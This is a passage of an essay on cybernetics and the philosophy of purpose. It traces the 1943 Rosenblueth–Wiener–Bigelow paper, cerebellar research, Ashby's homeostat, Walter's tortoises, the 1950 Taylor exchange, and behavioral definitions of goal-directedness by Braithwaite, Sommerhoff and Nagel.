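Wiener and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth about uncontrollable oscillation, and the 1943 paper used his answer, purpose tremor, as an analogy. A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious disorder at rest. When he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found this so similar to a machine with undamped feedback that they tentatively suggested the main function of the cerebellum is to control the nervous feedback involved in purposeful movement.

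Wiener later compared this patient with one who has the opposite fault. Late syphilis has damaged the part of the second man's spinal cord that receives sensation from his legs. He isn't paralyzed, but he kicks each leg forward as he walks, keeps his eyes on the ground and falls over if blindfolded. His nervous system gets too little information about what his legs are doing. The cerebellar patient gets that information, but Wiener thought his muscles probably respond to it in the wrong proportion. The tremor of Parkinson's disease, by contrast, typically appears at rest and often eases during a deliberate act, and Wiener mentions surgeons with the disease who operate quite efficiently. This contrast supports his case, because a fault in the loop that guides voluntary action should appear only during voluntary action.

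Patients often reach the goal eventually. *Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* describes a common clinical test in which a patient tries to touch his nose. The finger starts in the right direction, overshoots and hits the cheek, then swings a few times before reaching the nose. The worked example covers this milder case too, since a delayed loop with k slightly below 1 also swings before it settles.

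In the summer of 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth looked for hunting (feedback oscillation) in living tissue. At the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico, they used cats whose brains they had disconnected from the spinal cord. They detached the large muscle at the front of the thigh and fixed it to a lever under a known tension, often giving strychnine to strengthen the reflexes. With the right load, a tap made the muscle contract rhythmically, a response physiologists call clonus. The feedback loop runs from the spinal cord along a motor nerve to the muscle, and from the muscle's sense organs back to the cord.

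Wiener and Rosenblueth measured how single nerve pulses traveled through the parts of the loop, then used servo engineers' methods for analyzing hunting to calculate how fast the loop should oscillate. These methods assume that doubling a cause doubles its effect, and the cats' reflex came close to this only when the two men replaced the number of nerve impulses per second with its logarithm. The calculated frequency was about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly lay between about 12 and 17. Changes in the load affected the frequency much less than Wiener and Rosenblueth had expected.

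Wiener called the agreement excellent under the circumstances. It is a fair result for a calculation that used no measurements of the oscillation itself, though many theories could fit the full range of 7 to 30. He also said that they had worked under too much pressure, and that in 1947 they were repeating the experiments for a confirmation that "might amount to a refutation". Even if the result holds, it concerns a spinal reflex with no working connection to the brain. It supports the claim that nerve circuits can hunt like servomechanisms, but it doesn't test the claim about the cerebellum or bear on purpose.

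### The cerebellum after 1943

Neuroscientists still connect cerebellar tremor with feedback, but most now think the cerebellum has a different role. Sensory signals take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to reach the central nervous system, according to *Contribution of the Cerebellum to Predictive Motor Control* (Kakei, Lee and colleagues, 2019). A fast movement may be nearly over before any sensory signals about it arrive. The leading hypothesis is that the cerebellum compensates for this delay with a forward model, which uses a copy of the command sent to the muscles to predict what the body is about to do and feel. The forward model would then do for the arm what the record of past corrections did in the worked example.

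Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, tested this almost directly. Eleven patients and eleven people of similar age tried to keep a dot on a moving target by bending the elbow, without seeing their arms. The target's path combined fifteen sine waves, which made it hard to learn. The patients' corrections were as strong as the healthy people's but lagged considerably further behind the target. A model of the task reproduced the difference when it included a Smith predictor for the healthy group and omitted it for the patients. In the terms of the worked example, both groups had the same k, but the patients had more delay.

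The researchers then moved the patients' dot on the screen according to the hand's acceleration, so that the visible motion ran slightly ahead of the real one. This reduced the patients' over- and undershooting in simple reaches, so they could probably still make some use of feedback. However, the task involved only one joint, and a robot supported the arm's weight.

*Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* (2025) cites similar evidence from reaching and speech that patients with cerebellar ataxia still make robust corrections in mid-movement. They have more trouble adapting to a new demand that they could in principle learn to expect. The comparison with undamped feedback has therefore survived, but the guess that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback now looks at least incomplete. The feedback loop still works in these patients, but on the leading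 account they have lost the prediction that lets a slow loop be strong.

*Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar mechanisms in speech feedback control* (2026) fits a model of speech control to people with and without cerebellar degeneration, using their responses to altered sound of their own voices. In the model, the patients' predictions are less certain, so the system relies more on auditory feedback and overcorrects. Here the damage strengthens the correction, whereas in the arm study it lengthened the lag. Either change can push a loop toward oscillation, and both studies attribute the change they found to a weakened predictor. But the speech study also finds signs that degeneration disturbs the timing of movements.

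Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the cerebellum contains forward models. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement* (2025) argues that the evidence doesn't establish this. Damage to the cerebellum impairs coordination in ways that faulty timing could also produce, and cerebellar neurons carry sensory and motor signals together, so their activity isn't clear evidence of prediction. The essay proposes instead that the cerebellum lines up events in time. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) calls the evidence for a forward model strong, citing electrical recordings, genetics, imaging and clinical studies. *Corticocerebellar Effective Connectivity During Adapting to vs. Ignoring Delayed Visual Movement Feedback* (2026) attributes the forward model to the cerebellum together with a region of the parietal cortex. Bad timing would probably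 cause extra lag, as would lost prediction, so the lag that Zimmet and colleagues measured can't settle the matter by itself. Their fitted model favors prediction, but they didn't design it to test prediction against timing.

### Homeostat and tortoises

While Wiener was writing *Cybernetics*, two British researchers were building machines that people could watch pursuing a goal. One was W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who had argued in 1940 that an animal's adaptation was a kind of stable equilibrium. His homeostat, which he had running in 1948, consisted of four boxes, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled the current that its box sent to itself and the other three, and the incoming currents turned the magnets. After a push, the magnets either returned to the middle or swung to the ends of their range, depending on the direction and strength of the connections.

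Ashby then added a second, slower kind of feedback. When a magnet strayed beyond a fixed limit, a stepping switch changed some of the connections to new values taken from a table of random numbers. If the magnet was still out of bounds a few seconds later, the switch stepped again. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which allowed 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, or joined two magnets with a rod so that they had to move together, the machine went through settings until it reached a stable one. He called this property ultrastability.

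A thermostat with its wires reversed would heat a hot room until something broke. Ashby's homeostat could recover from that kind of fault because it changed its own corrections when they made things worse. It made these changes at random, and Ashby recognized that a random search would take hopelessly long once a great many parts all depended on one another. The homeostat had no goal in its surroundings, only the limits he had built into it. He later worked on a theorem about what any good regulator must contain.

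W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built machines that went after things. His first two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, date from 1948 and 1949. Each was a small three-wheeled cart under a shell, with a light sensor that turned with the front wheel, a contact that closed when the shell hit something, two motors and only two vacuum tubes. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning, so the tortoise wandered in loops while the sensor swept the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise headed roughly toward it. A very bright light started the steering again, so the tortoise veered off before reaching the lamp and hovered around it at a distance. After a bump, it alternated between pushing and turning until it was free.

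Walter's hutch had a bright lamp and a battery charger inside. A tortoise with a full battery kept away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive and the lamp stopped repelling the tortoise, which by Walter's account went in and recharged. A spectator would say it had gone home to feed. Yet no part of it measured the distance to the hutch, and the same lamp attracted or repelled it depending on its battery. The tortoise easily fits the looser 1943 definition, since its behavior "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. It less clearly fits the stricter one, in which an error controls the behavior, unless the error is something the spectator supplies.

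### The Macy conferences

The idea reached its largest early audience in New York, through the Josiah Macy Foundation. McCulloch had attended the 1942 meeting where Rosenblueth presented the material of the 1943 paper, and he arranged with the foundation to hold a series of meetings on feedback from 1946 to 1953. According to Gaian Systems, the series was first titled "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". About twenty people met for two days at a time and ate together, so that engineers and mathematicians would have to argue with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. After the first meeting, they planned a smaller one to explain the mathematics to those who knew little of it.

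McCulloch's *Recapitulation* comes from a companion conference that the New York Academy of Sciences held for a wider public in the autumn of 1946. He credited the 1943 paper with heralding the discussions, but he placed it in a long line that included James Watt's steam governor and Charles Bell's "nervous circle" of 1826. He also separated two questions that the paper had treated as one. Activity in closed circuits explains why a machine has an end at all, but which end it has depends on what the machine can compute from the differences it can detect. By that standard, a torpedo that steers by sound would have a source of noise as its end, and only its builders would be aiming at a ship.

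McCulloch also doubted that an animal's goals form a single ranking. Swallowing and inhaling at once would be fatal, so when two loops conflict, one has to block the other. He reported that rats deprived of both food and sex could prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food, so that their preferences formed a circle. He gave no details of the tests, but if such circles are real, an animal made of many feedback loops need not have one purpose that they all serve.

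In the discussion, F. H. Pike, a physiologist at Columbia University, pointed out that breathing counts as feedback only if it requires signals returning from the breathing muscles. He believed it did, unlike colleagues who thought the brain's respiratory center ran by itself, but he insisted that someone had to show it. He also rejected McCulloch's example because he saw no need to suppose that swallowing blocks breathing.

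The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead were the most enthusiastic about applying feedback to the study of society, and they urged Wiener to spend much of his time on it. Wiener sympathized but declined, arguing that good statistics need long runs under constant conditions and that societies change too fast to provide them. In a 1976 interview quoted in Gaian Systems, Mead called the 1943 paper "the first great paper on cybernetics", and Bateson said it had solved the problem of purpose, a mystery since Aristotle. Bateson also noted that it reported no experiment and described only the form of self-correcting mechanisms.

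When Ashby presented his homeostat to the Macy group in 1952, Bigelow said it might be a fine replica of something, but he couldn't see what.

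## The 1950 exchange between Richard Taylor and the authors

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, published "Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness" in *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the 1943 paper. He gave as his reason that the paper had become more important now that *Cybernetics*, which Wiener presented as starting from it, was widely read. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied on the pages that followed, without Bigelow, and Taylor closed the exchange with a short rejoinder. The three papers take up 23 pages, and Buckley (1968) reprinted them for social scientists in *Modern systems research for the behavioral scientist*.

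Taylor began politely, calling the 1943 essay "highly original and provocative". Rosenblueth and Wiener nevertheless complained that he seemed to object to almost everything in it.

### What counts as behavior

Taylor's easiest criticism to state is that the word "behavior", as the 1943 paper uses it, covers even a still object when others move around it, such as a milestone when a car goes by.

The argument is valid but does little to weaken the 1943 paper. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant to narrow the word "behavior" with adjectives, and their first distinction, between active and passive behavior, already excludes the milestone. Its behavior is passive, and the paper counted only active behavior as purposeful. There is also a good reason to define behavior by relations, since a definition that required movement over the ground would leave out a trout swimming hard to hold its place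 in a stream.

Taylor also objected to how the paper handled the difference between vague and general words. A word is general if it applies to many kinds of things, as "animal" does, and vague if there are cases in which nobody can say whether it applies, as with "bald". "Behavior", as defined in 1943, is extremely general but hardly vague, since the milestone clearly falls under it. "Purposeful" is vague, as the authors had admitted. Adding adjectives makes a word less general but not less vague, so one can divide purposeful behavior into any number of subclasses and still not know whether a given machine belongs in any of them.

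### Goals and end points

The next objection does more harm. It concerns the undefined word "correlation" in the 1943 account of a goal. Taylor took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. The trouble then follows in a few steps:

1. A goal is a final condition in which an object is definitely correlated with something else.
2. To be correlated with something is just to stand in some relationship to it.
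3. Wherever an object ends up, it stands in some definite relationship to other things.
4. So any condition in which an object ends up can count as its goal.

Rózsahegyi's *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (1969), a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", illustrates the point with a wall clock that has stopped at eleven. Its hands reached a definite angle to each other at a definite time, but nobody thinks the clock had been running in order to get there.

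Rózsahegyi uses the clock to explain what the authors meant, because the 1943 definition also requires the behavior to be *directed* to the final condition. The position of the stopped hands doesn't help explain how the clock ran beforehand, whereas one can't explain what a homing torpedo does without mentioning its target. This is a fair defense of the authors' intention, but it means that "correlation" adds nothing to the definition, which then depends entirely on "directed", the word that needed explaining.

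Taylor mentioned a stricter sense of "correlation", a constant relationship between kinds of things, such as that between a clock's two hands. He thought the authors meant the looser sense, and that substituting the stricter one would not alter their argument. The stricter sense would not fix the definition either. It would still include processes without a purpose, since rivers regularly end in the sea, and it would exclude some purposeful acts, since a man may look for gold all his life and find it once or never.

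Taylor also disputed the claim that a system may reach a *final* condition. A torpedo is finished when it explodes, but a cat that catches a mouse goes on to eat it and fall asleep. If "final" means last, the cat was hunting in order to sleep, or to do whatever else it was doing when the observer stopped watching. If "final" means the condition the cat was after, the definition is circular. In his rejoinder, Taylor cited the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935 that one can plausibly choose any actual result of a seemingly teleological process as its goal.

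Feedback offered Rosenblueth and Wiener a better test of purpose than the final condition. An observer can push the object off course and see which deviations it corrects, without waiting for the chase to end.

### Feedback without a goal

Taylor did not accept that feedback distinguishes purposeful behavior from other behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined negative feedback as control of an object by its margin of error from "a relatively specific goal". Taylor wrote in a footnote that the same idea could be expressed without mentioning a goal. In his definition, an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behavior act back on it indirectly and oppose whatever it is doing.

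If the two versions are equivalent, there is a short argument against the authors. Feedback is an arrangement of causes that one can describe completely without the word "goal", and a thing with such an arrangement may have no goal. So finding feedback in a machine does not show that it has a purpose.

But the two versions aren't equivalent, and a skydiver shows the difference. The faster he falls, the more the air resists him. His acceleration at speed v is g − cv², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c depends on his weight, his posture and the air. He speeds up until the two terms balance, at a steady speed V for which cV² = g. In Taylor's version this is negative feedback, or very close to it, because falling produces a resistance that opposes falling faster. In the 1943 version it is feedback only if V is a goal, which nobody believes. Yet one can rewrite the same equation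 as

acceleration = c(V + v)(V − v)

and now a margin of error, V − v, appears to control the fall. The skydiver even passes the test of being pushed, since he returns to V if an updraft slows him for a moment. Nothing in him or in the air measures the difference between v and V.

The authors could accept Taylor's goal-free wording, but then feedback occurs where there is no purpose. Or they could keep the word "goal" in the definition of feedback, as they had in 1943, but then an observer must still decide what the goal is before he can look for feedback.

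In 1943 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could deny that a falling body was purposeful because it was passive. The 1950 reply gave up this defense by counting the compass and the weighted roulette wheel as purposeful. It is hard to see why a wheel that tends to stop with its heavy side down has a purpose if a pendulum that comes to rest at its lowest point does not.

Rosenblueth and Wiener could still say that the compass and the weighted wheel are purposeful but not teleological, since signals from a goal don't correct the movement of either one. That would keep their classification consistent, but it would also confirm Taylor's complaint that their wider notion of purpose covers far too much. I think Taylor is right about this and that their reply made the problem worse.

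### Whose goal is it?

Taylor's remaining objection bears most directly on machines. He doubted that an observer could identify the goal of any inanimate thing without tacitly introducing human purposes. Applied to a homing torpedo, the argument would be that burning fuel, warming the water, making a noise, closing on a ship and exploding are all results of its run, and nothing physical marks one of them as the goal. An observer who names the ship as the goal does so because he knows what people build torpedoes for, so the purpose he claims to find in the torpedo is theirs.

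Rosenblueth and Wiener answered that human purposes are irrelevant. According to Rózsahegyi, they held that the designer's aims don't settle whether a machine is purposeful, because a servomechanism has its own goal. The goal of a torpedo that steers by sound is the source of the sound, the goal of a light-seeking machine is the light, and the goal of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit.

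Rosenblueth and Wiener also described a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behavior if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, opens by quoting this comparison.

If "analysis" means an account of how the car moves, the analyses of the two cars need not differ. But this shows that both cars have a purpose only if purpose belongs to that account, and Taylor denied that it does. The example also assumes that the purpose is already "clear", when the question was how anyone finds it.

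Still, the car supports the authors' case better than this suggests. Suppose an observer sees a car staying behind a runner and doesn't know whether it is hunting him or escorting him in a race. If the runner stops, an escort will stop too. If he steps behind a tree and leaves a heated dummy in the road, a car that seeks warmth will hit the dummy. The observer can run these tests without asking what anybody wanted, and the results can surprise him. So he is doing more than projecting a goal onto the machine. Taylor still has a smaller point, which is that the observer has to think of possible goals before he can test them, and he thinks of hunting and escorting because people use cars for such things.

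Rózsahegyi looks for a position between the two sides. She starts from a remark in the reply that goals can be positive or negative, since a light-sensitive machine may seek the light or avoid it. The light is the same in both cases, so it can't be the goal by itself. The goal has to be a relationship between the machine and the light, as the 1943 definition said, whatever the examples in the reply suggest. (The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related difficulty, that a final state lies in the future and can't send signals.) The relationship depends on how people wired the machine, so Rózsahegyi concludes that the machine's goal can't be explained without referring to human goals.

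She grants the authors that serving a human goal is not enough to make a machine goal-directed. A hunting rifle serves a human goal, but it fires the same way if someone pulls the trigger by accident, and the animal has no influence on how it works. A homing torpedo's whole operation changes when a target appears, so even considered apart from its users, it has a directedness that the rifle lacks.

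Her argument explains where a machine's goal comes from, not what the goal is. Suppose a factory worker crosses two wires, and the torpedo now turns away from every ship. Its builders' purposes haven't changed, but anyone who predicts its course from them will be wrong each time. Someone who watches it will soon conclude, correctly, that it avoids ships. Taylor could answer that such a torpedo is faulty and has no goal. That is a reasonable way to talk, but it means giving up the term that best describes what the torpedo does.

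### Recognizing purpose from the act

The disagreement over machines rested on a disagreement about method. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that if purpose is to have any significance in science, it must be recognizable from the nature of the act, without speculation about the structure or nature of whatever performs it. They said they had chosen their terms mainly to emphasize that people, as objects of scientific inquiry, do not differ from machines.

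People usually defend such a rule by saying that we can learn what other people are after only by watching what they do, which includes what they say. Taylor restricted this point to other people's purposes. He noted in the rejoinder that an agent doesn't have to wait and observe his own behavior to infer what his purpose might be.

The authors can't easily dismiss that exception, because the 1943 paper based the concept of purpose on our awareness of voluntary activity. If I know my purpose before I move, then my purpose isn't the pattern in my movements. People also know the purposes of acts that someone prevents or that they abandon at the last moment. In those cases there is no act in which to recognize a purpose, so a behaviorist can't explain this knowledge merely as better access to what the agent is about to do.

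The rule also confuses the evidence for a thing with the thing itself. A doctor relies on the rash to recognize measles, but measles is an infection. Similarly, behavior can be our only evidence of other people's purposes even if those purposes consist in something else. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave a good reason to require observable evidence before scientists talk about purpose, but it doesn't follow that purpose is nothing more than behavior. They needed this stronger claim to infer that two things share a purpose because they move in similar ways.

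Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor never explained what he meant by purpose, and that this omission weakened his criticisms. Taylor called the complaint fair but denied that the omission had this effect. He is right about the logic, since someone can show that a definition of "fish" wrongly includes whales without having a better definition. In this dispute, though, the two sides disagreed about which cases the definition wrongly included. To say that a compass or a torpedo lacks purpose, Taylor needed some idea of what purpose is, and he supplied one in his rejoinder.

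### Desire, belief and Ducasse

Taylor explained purposeful behavior by the agent's desires and beliefs. He credited the idea to C. J. Ducasse, who also taught at Brown. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), Ducasse had listed three requirements for a purposive act. The agent must believe in some law connecting the act with a result, for example that if the act occurs, the result will occur. The agent must also desire the result, and the desire and the belief must jointly cause the act.

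Ducasse reached this list through a theory of explanation. He held that to explain a fact, one supposes an earlier fact that was sufficient for it under a known law. Shaking an apple tree explains the fall of an apple because ripe apples fall when someone shakes the tree. Many apparent explanations by purpose use a different kind of law, such as that a plant will live only if it has moisture. The plant's survival can't explain the moisture, because the moisture came first and the survival merely depends on it. Ducasse wrote that the Devil then tempts us to think that some intelligence must have known the plant needed moisture, wanted it to live, and supplied the moisture for that reason.

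That would be a genuine explanation, Ducasse said, but it uses a new law. An agent who desires a result and believes it depends on a certain act is likely to perform the act. The future result enters the explanation only through the agent's desire and belief, so it doesn't have to cause anything or even happen. This kind of teleological explanation has to compete with mechanical ones on the usual grounds, such as simplicity and prior probability. It also needs independent evidence that the agent exists, which is usually lacking for the plant.

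This account easily explains why a prospector digs for gold where there is none, a case that is hard to explain by feedback. No signal reaches him from the gold, and he is never at any distance from it, so no margin of error can control his digging. His desire for gold and his false belief that it is there are enough to make his digging purposive.

Ducasse had also considered machines, 24 years before the exchange. In his example, drawing water from a tank lowers a ball float, which opens the intake until the water returns to its old level, so the disturbance brings about its own correction. Ducasse called the process automatic and "none the less purely mechanical". In his view, we call the restored level an "end result" rather than an effect only because we read into it our own interest in having the water there.

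*The Engineering of Purpose* uses the same device, the tank of a flush toilet, as its first example of feedback control. The chapter treats purposeful machines as the authors do, but its account of the tank's "desired level" gives Ducasse some support. A line inside most tanks marks the best water level for flushing, and a user can change the actual level by moving the float. The tank maintains its level whether or not anyone wants it, but the line matters only to someone who wants a working toilet. The correction is still real, since a tank with a wrongly set float maintains the wrong level just as steadily.

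Ducasse also distinguished purposive from non-purposive behavior in living things. He assumed nobody would say that a squirrel storing nuts believes it will otherwise starve next winter, or that it now wants to avoid starving then. In his view, its hoarding isn't purposive, though it may be what the psychologist Stevenson Smith had called "positive regulation". The prospector's digging may also be regulation, but it is purposive. In 1950, Taylor cited Smith's 1914 paper to make a similar point. Smith had collected many examples of what Rosenblueth and Wiener called teleological, and had described them as self-adjustment without connecting them with purpose. Taylor added that Perry had reviewed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam governor as examples.

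These precedents don't refute the thesis, but they suggest that the quarrel may have been partly about the word "purpose". All the parties agreed that some things correct themselves and that some agents act on beliefs and desires. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to apply "purpose" to the first group, which includes the second, while Taylor wanted to reserve it for the second. The remaining question is whether self-correction helps explain how a person acts on a purpose. The tremor of cerebellar patients suggests that it helps explain how a person carries the purpose out, but it explains much less about why he reaches for the glass.

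Taylor's broad use of "belief" weakens his own account. He included beliefs that the agent never thinks about. If a man's chair collapses under him, Taylor said, we may say he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about it. He wanted to treat desire in the same way. Without this extension, most everyday acts would not count as purposive. But the evidence for the man's belief is that he sat down without checking. A squirrel runs along a branch without checking, and a torpedo turns toward a sound without checking what made it. If a person's behavior is evidence of tacit belief, Taylor needs a reason why the squirrel and the torpedo don't have it too, and the obvious reasons concern what they are like inside or what else they can do.

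Ducasse's version leaves the same gap. He said that it makes no difference to his definition whether we describe belief and desire in terms of consciousness or in terms of neurons and nerve currents, and he concluded that mechanism and teleology are compatible. He could stay neutral because he thought behaviorists and their opponents seldom disagreed about whether a belief was present in a given case, only about how to describe it. But people do disagree about whether target-seeking machines have beliefs. If a belief can be a mechanism made of neurons, it takes a further argument to show that it can't be one made of vacuum tubes. So even if purpose requires belief and desire, it doesn't yet follow that machines can't have purposes, although Rosenblueth and Wiener would have to show a good deal more than feedback to establish that they can.

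### *Action and Purpose*

Taylor himself later gave up the causal account. In *Action and Purpose* (1966), he argued that when a person acts, the person causes the act, and that this does not just mean that a desire or belief inside him causes it. He also argued that no causal description can capture what it is to do one thing as a means to another.

The earlier view faces a difficulty because a desire and a belief can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Ducasse's example of a purposive act was a boy who shakes a tree to bring down an apple. But a boy holding the trunk might want the apple, know that a shake would bring it down, and be so excited by the thought that he trembles, shaking the tree and making the apple fall. His desire and belief have jointly caused the shaking, as Ducasse required, but he didn't shake the tree in order to get the apple. A defender of the causal account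 has to explain what the right way of causing is without appealing to purpose again.

Taylor responded in 1966 by treating acting for a purpose as something we can't analyze into anything simpler. This put him further from Rosenblueth and Wiener than he had been in 1950, when a machine with the right inner states could in principle have met his conditions. He also had to give up Ducasse's reconciliation of purpose with mechanism, which depended on desires and beliefs being causes like any others.

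## Attempts to define goal-directed systems by behavior alone

Taylor looked for purpose first in desires and beliefs, and later in the person who acts. Other writers of the period kept to observable behavior, as the 1943 paper had, but changed the definition. They asked whether a system reaches the same place despite different starting points and obstacles, instead of whether signals come back from a goal.

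R. B. Braithwaite, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, published a behavioral definition of goal-directedness in 1947 and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Gerd Sommerhoff gave another in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Ernest Nagel drew on Sommerhoff for his own version in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended it in lectures in 1977. All three tried to define precisely what biologists already saw in animals. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) sums up this approach in two notions, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A falcon shows both when it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes its flight when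 the prey moves.

### Three definitions

Braithwaite thought of behavior as a chain of events, each of which follows by causal laws from the one before it and from the circumstances outside the system. He called those circumstances the field conditions. Take a system in an initial state e. Each possible set of field conditions f then produces a chain, and the chain attains the goal Γ (the Greek letter gamma) if it ends in an event of that kind. Braithwaite's "variancy" is the collection of all the field conditions under which the goal comes about:

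V = all f such that the chain starting from e under f ends in Γ

The behavior is plastic with respect to Γ if V has more than one member. Braithwaite cared more about the variety of circumstances than the variety of means, so an animal that always reached its food by the same movements could still count as plastic if it did so in rain, wind and darkness.

Explaining behavior by its goal then means claiming that the likely conditions all fall inside V. Someone who can work out V from causal laws hardly needs the goal, because the laws already explain the behavior. Braithwaite thought goals were most useful in explanations when people knew V only from experience, having seen similar behavior succeed in many conditions. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj later used plasticity for nearly the opposite purpose, to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would say does not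 exist.

Sommerhoff wanted to capture how well a response fits the circumstances it meets. His "directive correlation" involves four things. At the start there is a variable C, which he called coenetic, from the Greek for "common", because it influences both of the next two. Later there is a response R and, at the same moment, a state of the surroundings E. Later still there is an outcome G. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to G, if two conditions hold over some range of values of C:

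1. Any change in C within the range changes both R and E.
2. Every pair of R and E that arises in this way leads to G, but an R from one pair combined with an E from another does not.

In the anti-aircraft problem, C is the plane's course while the gunners observe it, E is its path afterwards, and R is the direction in which the gun fires. If the plane had been heading north instead of east, the gun would have fired north instead of east. Both pairs of path and shot produce a hit, but a shot to the north would miss a plane that goes east.

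Sommerhoff applied the same scheme to quick reactions, learning and evolution, which differ in how much time separates C from G. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* also credits him with the example of the rat that swims through a flooded maze. Ashby, who built the homeostat, took an interest in the idea and restated it in the language of set theory in journal entries from 1958, which are listed on the journal's index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

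Nagel described a system by the states of its parts. He used the term "primary variation" for a change in one part that would take the system out of some condition G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" toward G if, over some range of primary variations, the other parts change so that the system soon returns to G or at least moves toward it. His main example was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90 percent. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster. If it sweats, they slow down and its muscles release water into the blood.

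Nagel added that the variables must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within certain limits any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Later values can still depend on earlier ones, and they must, because the kidneys can compensate for a drink only if it affects them.

### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to some machines, to two things that nobody thinks have goals, and to an animal that doesn't get what it is after.

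| Case and supposed goal | Braithwaite's plasticity | Sommerhoff's directive correlation | Nagel's independent, compensating variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: room at 20 degrees | Yes, in many kinds of weather | Yes, a cold night increases both the heat loss and the furnace's running time | Yes, furnace heat makes up for lost heat |
| Homing torpedo: contact with the ship | Yes, for many courses of the ship | Yes, a turn by the ship changes both its later path and the torpedo's | Yes, the torpedo's heading makes up for the ship's movement |
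| Marble in a bowl: rest at the bottom | Yes, from many starting points | No, the force can't fail to match the position | No, the position fixes the force |
| Pendulum: rest at the lowest point | Yes, after many kinds of push | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Cat at an empty mousehole: catching a mouse | No, the chain ends without a mouse | No, there is no mouse for the response to match | No, the cat never reaches the goal state |

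Systems that meet these definitions do so only within limits. A thermostat, for example, can't keep a house warm if the roof is gone. The definitions also exclude some things that look purposeful. Nagel did not count the knee jerk as goal-directed because it isn't persistent, meaning that the leg doesn't adjust its kick if something gets in the way.

The independence requirement excludes the marble because the marble's position determines the force on it. A marble of mass m, a small distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius r, is pushed toward the bottom by a force of about mgx/r, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A furnace, however, can stand idle in a freezing house or run at full power in a warm one. Sommerhoff's second condition excludes the marble in a similar way, because it compares matched pairs with mismatched ones. A gun can point the wrong way for the plane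 overhead, but a marble 1 centimeter from the bottom is never subject to the force that acts at 2 centimeters.

As the table shows, Braithwaite's definition wrongly includes the marble and the pendulum, and all three definitions, read literally, wrongly exclude the cat.

### The empty mousehole

In 1959 and again in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), Israel Scheffler used the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. The cat is plainly after a mouse, even if there is none in the house. This is a missing-goal problem for the 1943 definition, since an absent mouse sends no signals. Braithwaite's definition doesn't need signals, but it does need a chain of events that ends in the goal. Machines have the same problem. The delayed hand in the worked example never settles on the glass, yet it would be odd to say that it isn't reaching for it.

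Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could drop the requirement that this particular chain reach the goal. The crouch could count as directed toward a mouse because, under some other field conditions, the same behavior would have ended with a mouse. But it would also have ended with cream if someone had put a bowl within the cat's range. By that standard the cat at the mousehole is after cream too, and after a bird if it would have caught one that landed nearby. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. If having a goal just is behaving in a certain way, as a strict behaviorist holds, and the behavior fits all of these goals equally well, then there is no further fact for an observer to discover about which of them the cat has.

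Most defenders of the behavioral approach turned to statements about what would happen in other circumstances. They could say that a cat is after a mouse if it would chase and catch one that appeared. Sommerhoff's definition already mentions possible values as well as actual ones, and Nagel used the same kind of language about the kidneys. Tugby thinks this approach gives such theories their best chance, but shows how hard the condition is to state. Suppose the cat's owner would bring out some salmon just as a mouse appeared. The cat would go for the salmon, so the statement about the mouse is false, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse. Lowell Nissen raised a similar objection to Nagel in 1981, using the example of a person who means to unlock a door but would give up on seeing how forbidding the lock was.

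One can add that the cat's relevant physical and psychological properties must stay the same in the imagined case. That rules out the salmon case, because the salmon changes what the cat wants. But this addition relies on the cat's psychology, which the definition was supposed to do without. It also doesn't help with Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that means to kill but systematically misses its aim and only wounds its victims, because the bird would do the same in the imagined cases. Andrew Woodfield, who was not a behaviorist about goals, suggested in 1976 that the statement should say what would happen if there were no obstacles. Tugby replies that nobody can list all the possible obstacles, and that if "obstacle" means whatever keeps the goal from coming about, the statement is true of everything.

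These objections prove less than they seem to. Tugby points out that philosophers met the same counterexamples when they tried to define words like "fragile" by what a thing would do if struck. They did not conclude that glasses aren't fragile, or that dropping a glass is a poor way to test whether it is. The lack of a watertight definition may therefore be a problem with dispositions in general. Tugby takes it as a reason to consider whether dispositions and goal-directedness are both real properties that no statement about what a thing would do can replace.

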